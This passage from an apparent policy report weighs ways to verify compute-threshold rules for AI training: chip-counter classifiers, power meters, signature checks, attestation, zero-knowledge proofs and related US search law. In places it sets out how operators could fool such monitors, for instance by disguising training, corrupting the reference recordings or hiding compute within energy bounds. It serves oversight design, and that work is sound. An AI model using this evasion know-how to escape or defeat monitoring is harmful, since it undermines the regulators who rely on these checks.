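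The delay does little harm to detection. Waiting until midnight lets a developer with 10,000 H100s complete less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, though up to about a twelfth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The verifier also can no longer see whether a "yes" was a close call.

Even a one-bit answer can reveal valuable information. If the monitor answers "yes" whenever a chip trains, it reveals the dates of a lawful laboratory's training runs. It would reveal less if it subtracted the training that the operator has declared and answered "yes" only when the remainder exceeded the limit, because a lawful laboratory would then get "no" every day. The verifier should also be unable to change the question at will, since it could otherwise learn a new fact each week by installing a new classifier.

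The one-bit limit applies only to someone who has the answer and nothing else. Anyone with the readings the device used can calculate the answer and run any other analysis, including one that identifies the model. If the monitor also stores the raw readings, the short report protects the operator from people who receive only the report, but not from anyone who can access the stored readings.

### How long the records last

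Deleting readings as soon as the device has judged them gives the strongest privacy protection, but it prevents the verifier from rechecking them with better tools. Rahman and Tajdari's original classifier missed some disguises entirely, and after retraining it caught every disguise it had examples of. A verifier that had kept last year's readings could run the improved classifier over them and find runs it had missed.

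An operator could store its own telemetry and give the verifier only a short fingerprint of it, as in Shavit's scheme for snapshots of weights. A leak at the verifier would then expose no readings. If an alarm led to an inquiry, the operator would produce the readings and the verifier would check them against the fingerprint. A guilty operator could claim to have lost the file, so the rules would need to penalize missing records.

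To monitor training runs that last for months, a verifier must keep some record of past use. A single running total of undeclared training hours for each operator would be enough to show when the operator was approaching a limit, without recording the dates and sizes of individual jobs. Keeping daily totals for three years, about 1,100 numbers per operator, would reveal more, including when an operator's training grew or stopped.

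A deletion rule also has to cover copies kept for other reasons. According to Heim and colleagues, providers keep records for billing, maintenance, fraud prevention and legal duties, and how long they keep them depends on the kind of data. A monitor that erased its readings every 30 seconds would do little to protect a tenant if the maintenance system kept the same readings for a year.

### Measuring how much computing ran

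A rule with a compute threshold depends on how much computing is done, and every operation uses energy. A regulator might therefore hope to check only whether a site used more energy than its declared work required, without classifying the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion to the building study, calculates how much hidden computing this check could miss.

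The difficulty is that operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the measured operations ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers that take more energy to process. An operator can do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the verifier assume it used high-energy ones, and use the leftover energy for hidden work.

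Suppose declared work fills a share *h* of what the chip could do in its declared number format. The energy check then leaves room for hidden work of up to

*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*c* + *b*

as a multiple of that same capacity. Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, *c* is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating. Hidden work must also fit into the time left over, which limits it to (1 − *h*)*γ*, where *γ* is how much faster the hidden format runs. For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the measured costs were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, *b* comes to about 0.26 and *γ* is 2. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, and both then equal 1.16.

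In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in its declared format. That figure is for an operator with every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and hid at most 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even at 0.41 an energy check alone would be a weak way to enforce a threshold.

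If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own machine, the bound falls to 0.34. Assuming that the hidden work resembles the measured language-model calculations lowers it to 0.071, and assuming that the chip was already warm lowers it to 0.059. But rerunning the work requires the operator to hand it over, including the code and data, which a power meter was supposed to make unnecessary. Without the rerun, the check is almost uninformative. The rerun also helps only if the verifier can establish the chip's clock speed, for which no reliable method is ready. Otherwise the bound stays near 1.

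The bound applies only to the amount of computing, so it can't distinguish a hidden weather simulation from a hidden training run of the same size. Kimpson and colleagues measured one model of chip and have not extended the calculation to a building.

### Declaring every kind of work

A signature check needs no examples of prohibited training, but it collects more from lawful operators. In the version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors get temporary access to an operator's code to be sure which work they are recording. One of the paper's sample signatures specifies the model, the number format and the size of the cluster. An outsider would otherwise have to infer these from power readings, with some chance of error.

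Disclosure is also ongoing, because an operator that replaces its model or starts a new service has to declare the change and have it recorded. The dates of these declarations would outline its product plans. This is a minor nuisance for a company that runs one public model, but for a laboratory preparing an unreleased one, it could be worse than a classifier that monitors the same chips and reports once a day.

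Kimpson found that a single detector could accept prompt reading, answer writing and idling together, so the verifier needs recordings of each but not a separate labelled signature for each. The verifier might then destroy the recordings and keep only the detector. But a little tampering could ruin it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, about 5% of the total, the monitor missed every window of one disguised run.

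As Kimpson describes it, a variant in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have the verifier record permitted work on its own hardware. Inspectors could stay out of the operator's data centre, but the operator would have to send them its software, and recordings from the verifier's chips would have to match the behaviour of the operator's chips. A signature check suits a site that runs one or two stable jobs and has agreed to run nothing else. In a cloud where thousands of customers write their own programs, a classifier would reveal less about each customer and raise fewer needless alarms than a signature check.

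### Pooling measurements from many operators

Chip designers face a similar problem. They want to know how customers use their products for commercial reasons, but customers don't want to tell them. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a system that collects performance data from many chips without tracing it to a user.

Each participating chip measures only one in every *N* of the small programs it runs, starting from a random point. If *u* users run the same application, the chance that at least one of them measures a given program is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵘ. With 1,000 users each measuring one program in 100, that chance is about 99.996%. The chip counts how many of its measurements fall into each range and encrypts the counts. It sends them through Tor, a network that conceals the sender's internet address, to a server that adds up all users' counts.

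The type of encryption lets the server add the counts without reading them. A count *c* becomes *gᶜrⁿ* mod *n*², where *g* and *n* are public and *r* is a fresh random number. Multiplying two encrypted counts adds the exponents, so the result is the encrypted form of *c*₁ + *c*₂. Only the chip designer has the decryption key, and the designer receives only the totals. In a simulation of 100,000 chips, the system covered more than 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed programs by 0.045% on average. One rented server, at about $6,000 a year, could handle the load.

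McDougall and colleagues also considered differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one can tell whether a particular person's data is in a total. They rejected it because the noise spoiled the detailed histograms that designers need, though it might be more tolerable to a regulator who wanted one coarse total. The privacy of their own scheme depends on the server and the designer not colluding. The designer also receives a fingerprint for each application, so it could presumably run a public program itself, compute the fingerprint and learn how popular that program is, though not who uses it.

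Penrose can't be used for enforcement because its main protection prevents a regulator from identifying violators, who wouldn't opt in to a voluntary system anyway. A regulator could use such a system to estimate how much of a country's AI compute goes to training, which would help it choose a sensible threshold. The encrypted addition could still be useful for monitoring a single operator. If each of the operator's chips sent an encrypted daily count of training hours, a separate server could add the counts, and the verifier would decrypt only the total. The verifier wouldn't learn how many jobs ran or which chips they ran on.

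### Options that monitor no workloads

Customer identity checks focus on who is renting compute. Heim and colleagues suggest that the few customers able to train leading models could undergo something like the enhanced checks banks apply to risky clients, which may include commissioned reports on a company's ultimate owners. Customers can falsify much of the ordinary identity data, such as addresses and device details, but billing records are very hard to falsify and are enough to clear most customers without telemetry. Identity checks miss a well-known customer that trains secretly, and an operator with its own chips has no provider to check it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a customer turned away by one provider can also split its work among others or move to another country.

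Developers could instead report their own large runs and accept occasional audits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes what auditors might examine, including the data centre itself, activity logs from the chips and transcripts of training. Unaudited operators would disclose only their reports. Without constant monitoring, though, the threat of being caught and fined has to be large enough to deter hidden runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would gain $100 million from an unreported run, auditors visit one operator in five each year, and a visit uncovers such a run half the time. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than $1 billion. Rare audits therefore need heavy penalties or good tips about where to look.

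*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among its layers of verification. These can produce tips without any readings from chips, but they can still intrude on privacy. An engineer in an interview could reveal a model's design, the reasons for a failed run and a colleague's private opinions, none of which appears in a power trace.

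Entity-based regulation applies duties to a company because of its characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount on AI research each year. The company might have to publish a safety policy, protect its models from theft and report serious incidents, however many training runs it does. The regulator would need the company's accounts and evidence of its safety practices, and would have no reason to watch companies that merely rent chips. This approach avoids having to estimate each run's size, and it covers risky uses of a finished model, which a training monitor would not. It would miss a small company that made an unexpected advance, a government's secret project, or a developer that split its spending among several subsidiaries. A rule that bans particular runs would still need some way to find them.

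| Option | What lawful operators disclose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters with a daily verdict | One answer a day, if nobody keeps the readings | Unfamiliar disguises; falsified readings |
| Meter for a whole building | The site's total power, at least twice a second | Small runs; loads smoothed by batteries; which tenant was responsible |
| Check on total energy | Energy use, and the declared work itself if the verifier reruns it | The type of work; large amounts of hidden computing |
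| Signature check | Every kind of work they plan to run | Training that entered the reference recordings |
| Anonymous pooling | A share of a combined total | Every individual violator |
| Customer identity checks | Names, owners, payment details and amount rented | Known customers who train secretly; operators with their own chips |
| Self-reporting with audits | Large runs, and detailed records if audited | Unreported runs that auditors never reach |
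| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know and are willing to say | Small or tightly controlled teams |
| Entity-based regulation | Company finances and safety practices | Developers outside the definition; individual runs |

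## How can operators and regulators both trust the monitor?

A monitor that reports one answer a day protects a lawful operator's privacy only if it reports nothing else. The regulator, meanwhile, worries that the operator has tampered with the device so that the answer is always "no". Sealing the device against tampering also stops the operator from checking it for hidden functions, but an operator who is allowed to open it could also change what it reports.

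The regulator's worry is realistic. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that someone with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. An operator that owns its machines has that control. The operator's worry is realistic too, because the monitor's readings could identify a model or show when a laboratory trains, and a software update could start sending the readings out without any visible change to the device.

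### What nuclear inspectors learned

Arms inspectors have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector may need to confirm that the object in a container is a genuine warhead, for example before its owner dismantles it under a treaty. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design.

Sometimes a coarse measurement is enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a case from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons along the closed canister, which revealed almost nothing about how a warhead worked.

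Confirming that a warhead is genuine takes more detail, so engineers developed the information barrier. A detector and a computer sit inside a sealed box, the computer analyses the radiation, and the inspectors see only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into routine use. The hard part is that the owner has to be sure the box can't leak information, and the inspectors have to be sure nobody has rigged it to show green. One partial remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspectors choose some at random to take apart.

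The computer in the box can apply two kinds of test. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It needs no reference warhead, but a fake with the right properties will pass. A template test compares the object with a recording of a real warhead. This is harder to fool, but both sides must first be satisfied that the recorded warhead was genuine.

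AI monitors fall into the same two types. A workload classifier looks for attributes of training, while a signature check compares activity with a template recorded from declared work. An operator that secretly trains while the verifier records the template corrupts it, as a state would by supplying a fake warhead as the reference.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording their design. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a grid of detectors, each of which the owner has loaded with a hidden count. The owner loads 700 where 300 neutrons should arrive and 900 where 100 should arrive. With a genuine warhead every detector ends at about 1,000, so the grid contains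 no picture of the design. A fake leaves some detectors too high or too low. The inspector randomly assigns one set of detectors to the reference warhead and another to the one under test, so an owner who had matched the counts to a fake would risk exposure.

This design stores no secret measurement that someone could steal. A chip's power draw can't cancel out as neatly, because its workload keeps changing. A chip monitor therefore has to either work like the sealed box or rely on cryptographic proofs about the computation itself.

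### A design that both sides could check

Rahman and Tajdari list three hardware requirements for a monitor like theirs: a path for the readings that the operator can't tamper with, a signed channel that carries the telemetry to the verifier, and a secure start-up process that prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. These mainly address the regulator's worry, but with some additions, the same tools can reassure the operator.

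Before the monitor is installed, both sides read its source code, including the classifier, its threshold and the format of its report. Each side compiles the code separately and calculates a hash of the result, the same kind of fingerprint that Shavit's scheme uses for weights. If the hashes match, both sides have the same program. Even a one-character change would produce a different hash, so neither side could alter the program unnoticed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could reject any update that several parties had not approved.

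At start-up, each layer of software checks the signature on the next before running it, a process called secure boot. The chip then attests to the result by using its secret key to sign the hash of the running program together with a fresh random number from the regulator. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording. The operator should get a copy of the signed reply, because it confirms that the running program is the one its engineers read.

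Attestation proves which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program's inputs are true. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a secure, trusted component will return a corrupted answer if it is given corrupted data.

The readings need protection from the moment the chip takes them. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters, which would work like today's performance counters except that the user could not reset them. If the tally were kept in ordinary memory, an operator could still erase a day's evidence by cutting the power shortly before midnight. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest counters that can only increase and that keep their value without power. Frequent writing wears out permanent memory, so a chip might save the count once an hour and use a small capacitor to save it once more when the power fails.

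The regulator could instead install its own sensor, such as the current probe in Kimpson's experiment. The regulator would then not have to trust the chip, but the operator would have someone else's device taking detailed readings in its data centre. The computer attached to the probe would need the same open code and attestation.

The classifier runs on site, deletes its readings, and sends out only a signed message containing the date, the site's identifier, the program's hash, the regulator's latest random number, and a verdict of "yes" or "no". If the message travels unencrypted through the operator's equipment, the operator can read it first and block anything of the wrong length or at the wrong time. Many signature methods have the device choose a random number, and a rigged device could hide a little information in that choice. A method that allows only one valid signature for each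 message prevents this.

**When someone disputes the verdict.** An operator may reject a "yes" from the monitor, or a regulator may doubt a long run of "no" answers. The agreement should set out who can demand an inspection and what the inspectors may see. The least intrusive step is to check the monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Shavit would let an operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre send the machine, with its storage removed, to a neutral site.

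The inspectors can also run known training and see whether the monitor flags it, but a signature check can pass this test and still miss disguised training. Training in the reference recordings left Kimpson's monitor unable to detect training under one disguise, yet the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The inspectors would have to try disguised training as well.

If the monitor turns out to be sound, the next step is to inspect the work itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections as its model, which one member state can request when it suspects another. An operator can refuse to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the rules could define refusal as a procedural violation, separate from the offence under investigation. That distinction matters because a lawful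 operator might have good reasons to refuse, and it should not be found guilty of hidden training for doing so.

### How much of this exists

The most ambitious version of the design, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions passing in either direction. It would combine detailed records from many chips into a short signed claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact number.

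A guarantee processor has access to far more than a monitor that reads nine counters does. The operator's protection would depend on the processor's design, which Petrie and colleagues want to be fully open source, and on the encryption of any data that leaves it. If either failed, the operator's weights and data could leak, along with its power readings. But the processor could provide information that counters can't, including how much computing a run used.

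The proposal also allows for enforcement. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the chip's keys and could be set to destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might, for example, block the chip unless it received a firmware update every three months. A lawful operator would then depend on whoever issues the updates. They say a version limited to verification would give states no coercive power they don't already have, which is a good reason for an operator to insist on that version.

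False alarms from the enclosure could be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, an operator with 10,000 chips would have nearly three false alarms a day. O'Gara and colleagues note that such alarms could interrupt training, so the response would have to be milder than destroying the chip.

| Part of the design | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
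| Agreed code and hash | Ordinary software practice | A procedure for approving changes |
| Secure boot and attestation | Built into the H100 and some newer chips | Assurance against an owner who can open the machine |
| Trustworthy readings | NVML counters; current probes in laboratories | Counters that the owner can't reset or forge |
| Classifier on site | Research software | Trials in commercial data centres |
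| Tamper-proof enclosure | Small security devices that erase their keys | A version for AI chips, which run much hotter |
| Guarantee processor | Open designs for simpler security chips | A working prototype |

Existing security features were not designed to let a state monitor a rival's chips. According to Monfared and colleagues, researchers have already broken the H100's confidential-computing protections at low cost, and Nvidia says the feature is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. That may be acceptable when a cloud company monitors its tenants, who never touch the hardware, but it is much less acceptable when the chips are in the rival's own data centre.

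*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering and similar mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. It argues that no chip can resist every attacker, so regulators should aim for tamper evidence, which lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has interfered. Petrie and colleagues think early versions could use existing confidential computing, a custom network card in place of the guarantee processor, and ordinary locks, seals and cameras.

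*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes separate devices that could be added to chips already in use. Network taps, for example, would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Both sides would also need to vet these devices, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet. In the meantime, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. Delay in building a trustworthy monitor could therefore leave lawful operators with more intrusive inspection.

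### Checking weights after the fact

Shavit's scheme needs no classifier, because the operator accounts for each hashed snapshot of its weights with a transcript of the training behind it.

The regulator receives hashes of the weight snapshots, which it can't turn back into weights, and hashes of the transcripts. From these it could learn when each chip logged a snapshot and roughly how many runs the operator had reported. The operator discloses the weights, data and settings only to the trusted cluster, so its privacy depends heavily on that cluster's security. A leak from the cluster could expose the model itself, whereas a leak from a power monitor might reveal the model's size.

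A hash can also reveal something if the regulator can guess what produced it. Anyone can download an open model, divide it in the usual ways and hash each slice. If an operator served that model unmodified under its own brand, a regulator might find a match. The firmware could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing it, and the operator would disclose that number only on the trusted cluster.

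Proving that a transcript is genuine is harder. When the cluster reruns a segment of training, the test has to allow small differences from the saved weights, because hardware noise makes every run slightly different. Researchers have found ways to pass earlier versions of this test with false transcripts.

Shavit suggests that the operator commit to its data and settings before training by having the chip log a hash of them. The operator can't yet know which weights the later snapshots will capture, so it can't invent a training history that produces them. This is hard to apply to some reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become its training data and nobody can list them in advance.

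The firmware also has to find the weights in memory. One solution is to have a server that the regulator trusts examine and sign the operator's program before the chip will run it. Shavit describes this as more invasive, and it would involve the regulator in the operator's everyday work, which the hashes were supposed to avoid.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the trusted cluster. The operator publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the operator to one set of weights without revealing them, and then proves that it ran a particular calculation correctly with those weights. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights or data.

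*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the computing resources such proofs require. The figures come from different machines and security settings, so they show the scale of the problem but can't be used to rank the systems.

| What the operator proves | Model | Cost of making the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a 2,048-token prompt | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
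| Writing text | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 174 tokens a minute |
| Writing text, using the commercial system Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |

Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so it is much easier to prove than full training. Even so, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a run that occupied 10,000 chips for 50 days would take the same chips about 137 years.

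Proofs are slow because they use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers instead of the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do well. The prover must also account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights used 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and that the proof could run on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

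Proofs are more practical for small jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes about 17 or 31 seconds to prove each step, depending on how many weights the fine-tuning adds. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and a laptop could check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds. The system could therefore help a company prove how it adapted a model for a customer.

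Another approach is to prove how well the finished model performs. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. It leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, so it can't establish how much computing went into training and wouldn't help enforce a compute threshold.

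Even with faster proofs, the regulator would need a meter or some other way to account for the rest of the operator's computing capacity. A proof shows that the operator performed the calculation it declared, but not that its other chips were idle.

Proofs might be better used to verify the monitor's own verdict. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier runs each window of readings through 400 decision trees, which takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. The chip could sign its readings, and the operator could run the classifier on its own computer. Without sharing the readings, the operator could then send the regulator the verdict and a proof that the agreed classifier had produced it from the signed readings. Neither side would need to trust the computer that ran the classifier, but both would still have to trust the chip's measurements.

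### When confidential computing hides the telemetry

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work to protect it from whoever runs the machine, but monitoring requires protecting the measurements from the customer. Nvidia advises disabling telemetry for such work, which would leave a counter-based monitor without data. Monfared and colleagues add that even with telemetry on, confidential mode doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the resources a customer has used.

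A sensor on the power cable would still work with confidential computing, because encryption doesn't hide how much current the chip draws. This helps the regulator, but it also means that confidential computing doesn't fully hide the customer's work. A company using it to keep a model's design secret would have to worry about who owned the sensor.

The monitor could also run inside the protected environment, alongside the customer's work. The attestation would cover both programs, so the customer could check the monitor's hash before loading any data, and the provider could confirm that the monitor was present without seeing the work. But the customer would have to accept someone else's code running next to its secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the more of the chip's state a monitor can reach, the greater the risk of a leak, so a monitor limited to a few counters should be easier to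 accept than one that can read memory.

Such a monitor would also have to cover work spread over many chips. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support this, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Meanwhile, a provider could let customers turn off telemetry if they rented too few chips to approach the compute threshold. A clinic processing patient records on eight chips would keep its full protection, and the regulator would lose very little useful information.

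### Should the classifier be public?

Lawful operators have good reasons to want a published classifier. A company could run it on its own servers before the rule took effect and find out, for example, that its prefill machines would trigger an alarm every day. It could also challenge a verdict by showing which feature caused it. Outside researchers could measure false-positive rates on kinds of work that the developers had left out.

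An evader could use the same information to practise evading the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader's access to the classifier's inner workings as a disaster, yet they are releasing their own classifier and inviting others to defeat it. These positions are compatible if the released version is for research and a regulator uses a different one. Shavit would keep some of the regulator's tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods, because an operator who doesn't know how the regulator will check a transcript takes a bigger risk by faking it.

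How much publishing the classifier would help evaders probably depends on the size of the run. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises for training spread over several chips, and the classifier caught each at least 99.6% of the time. However, the evaders in those tests had not studied its inner workings, so nobody knows how much publication would help someone hide a run on thousands of chips. This is worth testing, because a rule that covers only very large runs might still work with a public classifier.

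If the classifier has to stay secret, the regulator could still give the operator some protection by sealing it inside an open program that both sides had inspected. The program would pass the classifier the agreed readings and release only one "yes" or "no" a day. This limits how much information can leak but not which information, because the daily answer could instead reveal, for example, whether the operator was running a particular competitor's model.

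The regulator could address this by giving the operator the classifier's hash at the start and publishing the classifier when a new version replaced it, perhaps every three months. The operator could then check the published classifier against the hash and test whether it did what the regulator had said. Reviewers whom both sides accept could inspect it earlier, under a duty of secrecy. Evaders would learn only about the retired version, although that might be similar enough to its successor to help them. A lawful operator flagged in the first week would need access to the reviewers straight away, since it could not wait three months to find out why.

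## What does the law say about collecting and reusing this data?

A sealed monitor can limit what leaves an operator's site, but only the law limits what a provider or regulator may do with readings it already holds. In the United States, the main limit on the government is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A judge asks whether officials carried out a search and, if they did, whether it was reasonable. If there was no search, the amendment doesn't protect the operator, however much the officials learned. No court seems to have ruled on telemetry from AI chips. The closest cases concern thermal imaging of a house, household electricity meters, drug-sniffing dogs and mobile phones.

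### Heat, electricity and inference

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents had searched Danny Kyllo's Oregon home in 1992 when they pointed a thermal imager at it from a vehicle outside. The image was crude and showed no people or activity, but the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest, and the agents concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The government argued that the device had detected only heat from the outside surface. The majority answered that a microphone on the outside of a phone booth also picks up only sound that reaches the outside, and the Court had long treated that as a search. The majority also rejected the idea that information is exempt if officers have to infer it. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that heat enters the public domain once it leaves a building.

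Rahman and Tajdari defend the NVML counters on the grounds that their monitor reads no code or data. The government made a similar argument in *Kyllo* about a thermal imager, which did not show the marijuana plants inside the house. Under *Kyllo*, a measurement can be a search even if it reveals nothing private until someone interprets it.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to electricity in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city's utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. Appliances draw power differently, so the data could show which ones a household owned and when it used them. The court held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one, because utility staff gathered it, the city had promised not to give it to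 the police without a warrant or court order, and heavy electricity use was not a crime. The meters also cut costs and helped the utility restore power after a failure. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or if officials outside the utility could get them more easily.

Both warnings apply to a chip monitor. It would read each counter once a second, 900 times as often as Naperville read its meters, and its purpose is to find violations. A provider that collects readings to maintain its machines is in much the same position as the utility. If it runs a classifier over the same readings for a regulator, it can no longer rely on the strongest part of the city's defence.

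### Business premises

Both of those cases concerned homes. In *Dow Chemical* (1986), the Court had let the government photograph an industrial complex from the air, and the majority in *Kyllo* distinguished that decision because such a site lacks the special protection of a home. A data centre is much more like Dow's plant than Kyllo's home, so an agency's measurements from outside one might not count as a search.

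Businesses have some protection against demands for their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A compute provider with a list of customers is in a similar position. But the Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, whose premises inspectors may enter without a warrant if the law limits their discretion. Whether judges add AI computing to that group may matter more to American data-centre owners than *Kyllo* does.

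Foreign operators have less protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Norwegian neocloud whose readings reach an American agency would have to rely mainly on Norwegian and European law.

### Tests that reveal only a violation

Some measurements are not searches under the Fourth Amendment because they can reveal so little. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a package, found white powder and called federal agents, who tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search. It could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and a negative result would not distinguish sugar from talcum powder. Because Congress had made private possession of cocaine illegitimate, the owner had no legitimate privacy interest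 in the result.

The Court extended this rule to traffic stops in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). While one trooper wrote a driver a speeding warning, another walked a drug dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, which contained marijuana. The majority said the sniff revealed only something nobody had a right to possess. It distinguished *Kyllo* because a thermal imager could also detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a nightly sauna.

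The legal comparison depends on what a monitoring method can reveal, not on what it happens to find. A monitor that sends the regulator only "yes" or "no" is somewhat like the drug-sniffing dog, so this one-bit design has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. A monitor that sends raw readings is more like the thermal imager, because the regulator can infer a model's identity or a laboratory's schedule from them.

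False alarms weaken the comparison, though lawyers disagree about how much. Justice Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited a study in which dogs gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time in artificial tests. He argued that a sniff is the first step in a search, since officers then open the trunk and see whatever is inside. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* replies that a mistaken alert still reveals nothing private, because it tells the officer only that drugs are probably present. FindLaw is right under the majority's reasoning, but Souter's account describes compute monitoring better, because an operator flagged for serving chatbot users might have to hand over those users' requests to clear itself.

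Lawful AI training is the more serious problem. After Colorado legalised small amounts of marijuana for adults, its police still had dogs trained to detect the drug. One dog, Kilo, gave the same alert for marijuana, methamphetamine, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. He alerted at Kevin McKnight's truck, where officers found a pipe with methamphetamine residue. In *People v. McKnight* (2019), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the sniff was a search under the state constitution because it could detect lawful possession. Police therefore needed probable cause before using such a dog, and the court excluded the pipe as evidence. The court described an alert to legal marijuana as "a kind of false positive", even when the dog had correctly detected the drug.

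Kilo, the drug dog in *McKnight*, could alert to marijuana that was legal to possess. A classifier that detects training has the same defect, because most training breaks no rule. *McKnight* binds only Colorado, and three of the seven justices dissented, but its reasoning follows directly from the federal cases. A signature check is even less like a dog that detects only contraband, because it reacts to any undeclared work.

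A monitor that subtracted declared training before reporting a result would come closer to meeting the rule in *Jacobsen*, if it could also measure the size of a run. Even then, the rule might not apply. The Court discussed only contraband, whereas an unlawful training run is usually unlawful because of its size or because nobody reported it. A government would be unwise to assume that a one-bit monitor needs no other legal justification.

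### Records held by a provider

A tenant's readings usually belong to its provider's records, which fall under the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Court repeated in *Jacobsen* that the doctrine holds even if the customer expected the recipient to use the information only for a limited purpose. So a cloud customer could hardly object that it had accepted power readings only for billing and cooling.

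The Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because such records show almost everywhere a person goes and nobody can carry a phone without producing them.

*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further, deciding on 29 June by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of a phone's location data from Google was a search. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. Police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant requiring Google to supply this data for every phone near the bank. They narrowed the list in stages, obtaining up to two hours of movements for some users and finally three names. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the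 warrant had made the search reasonable.

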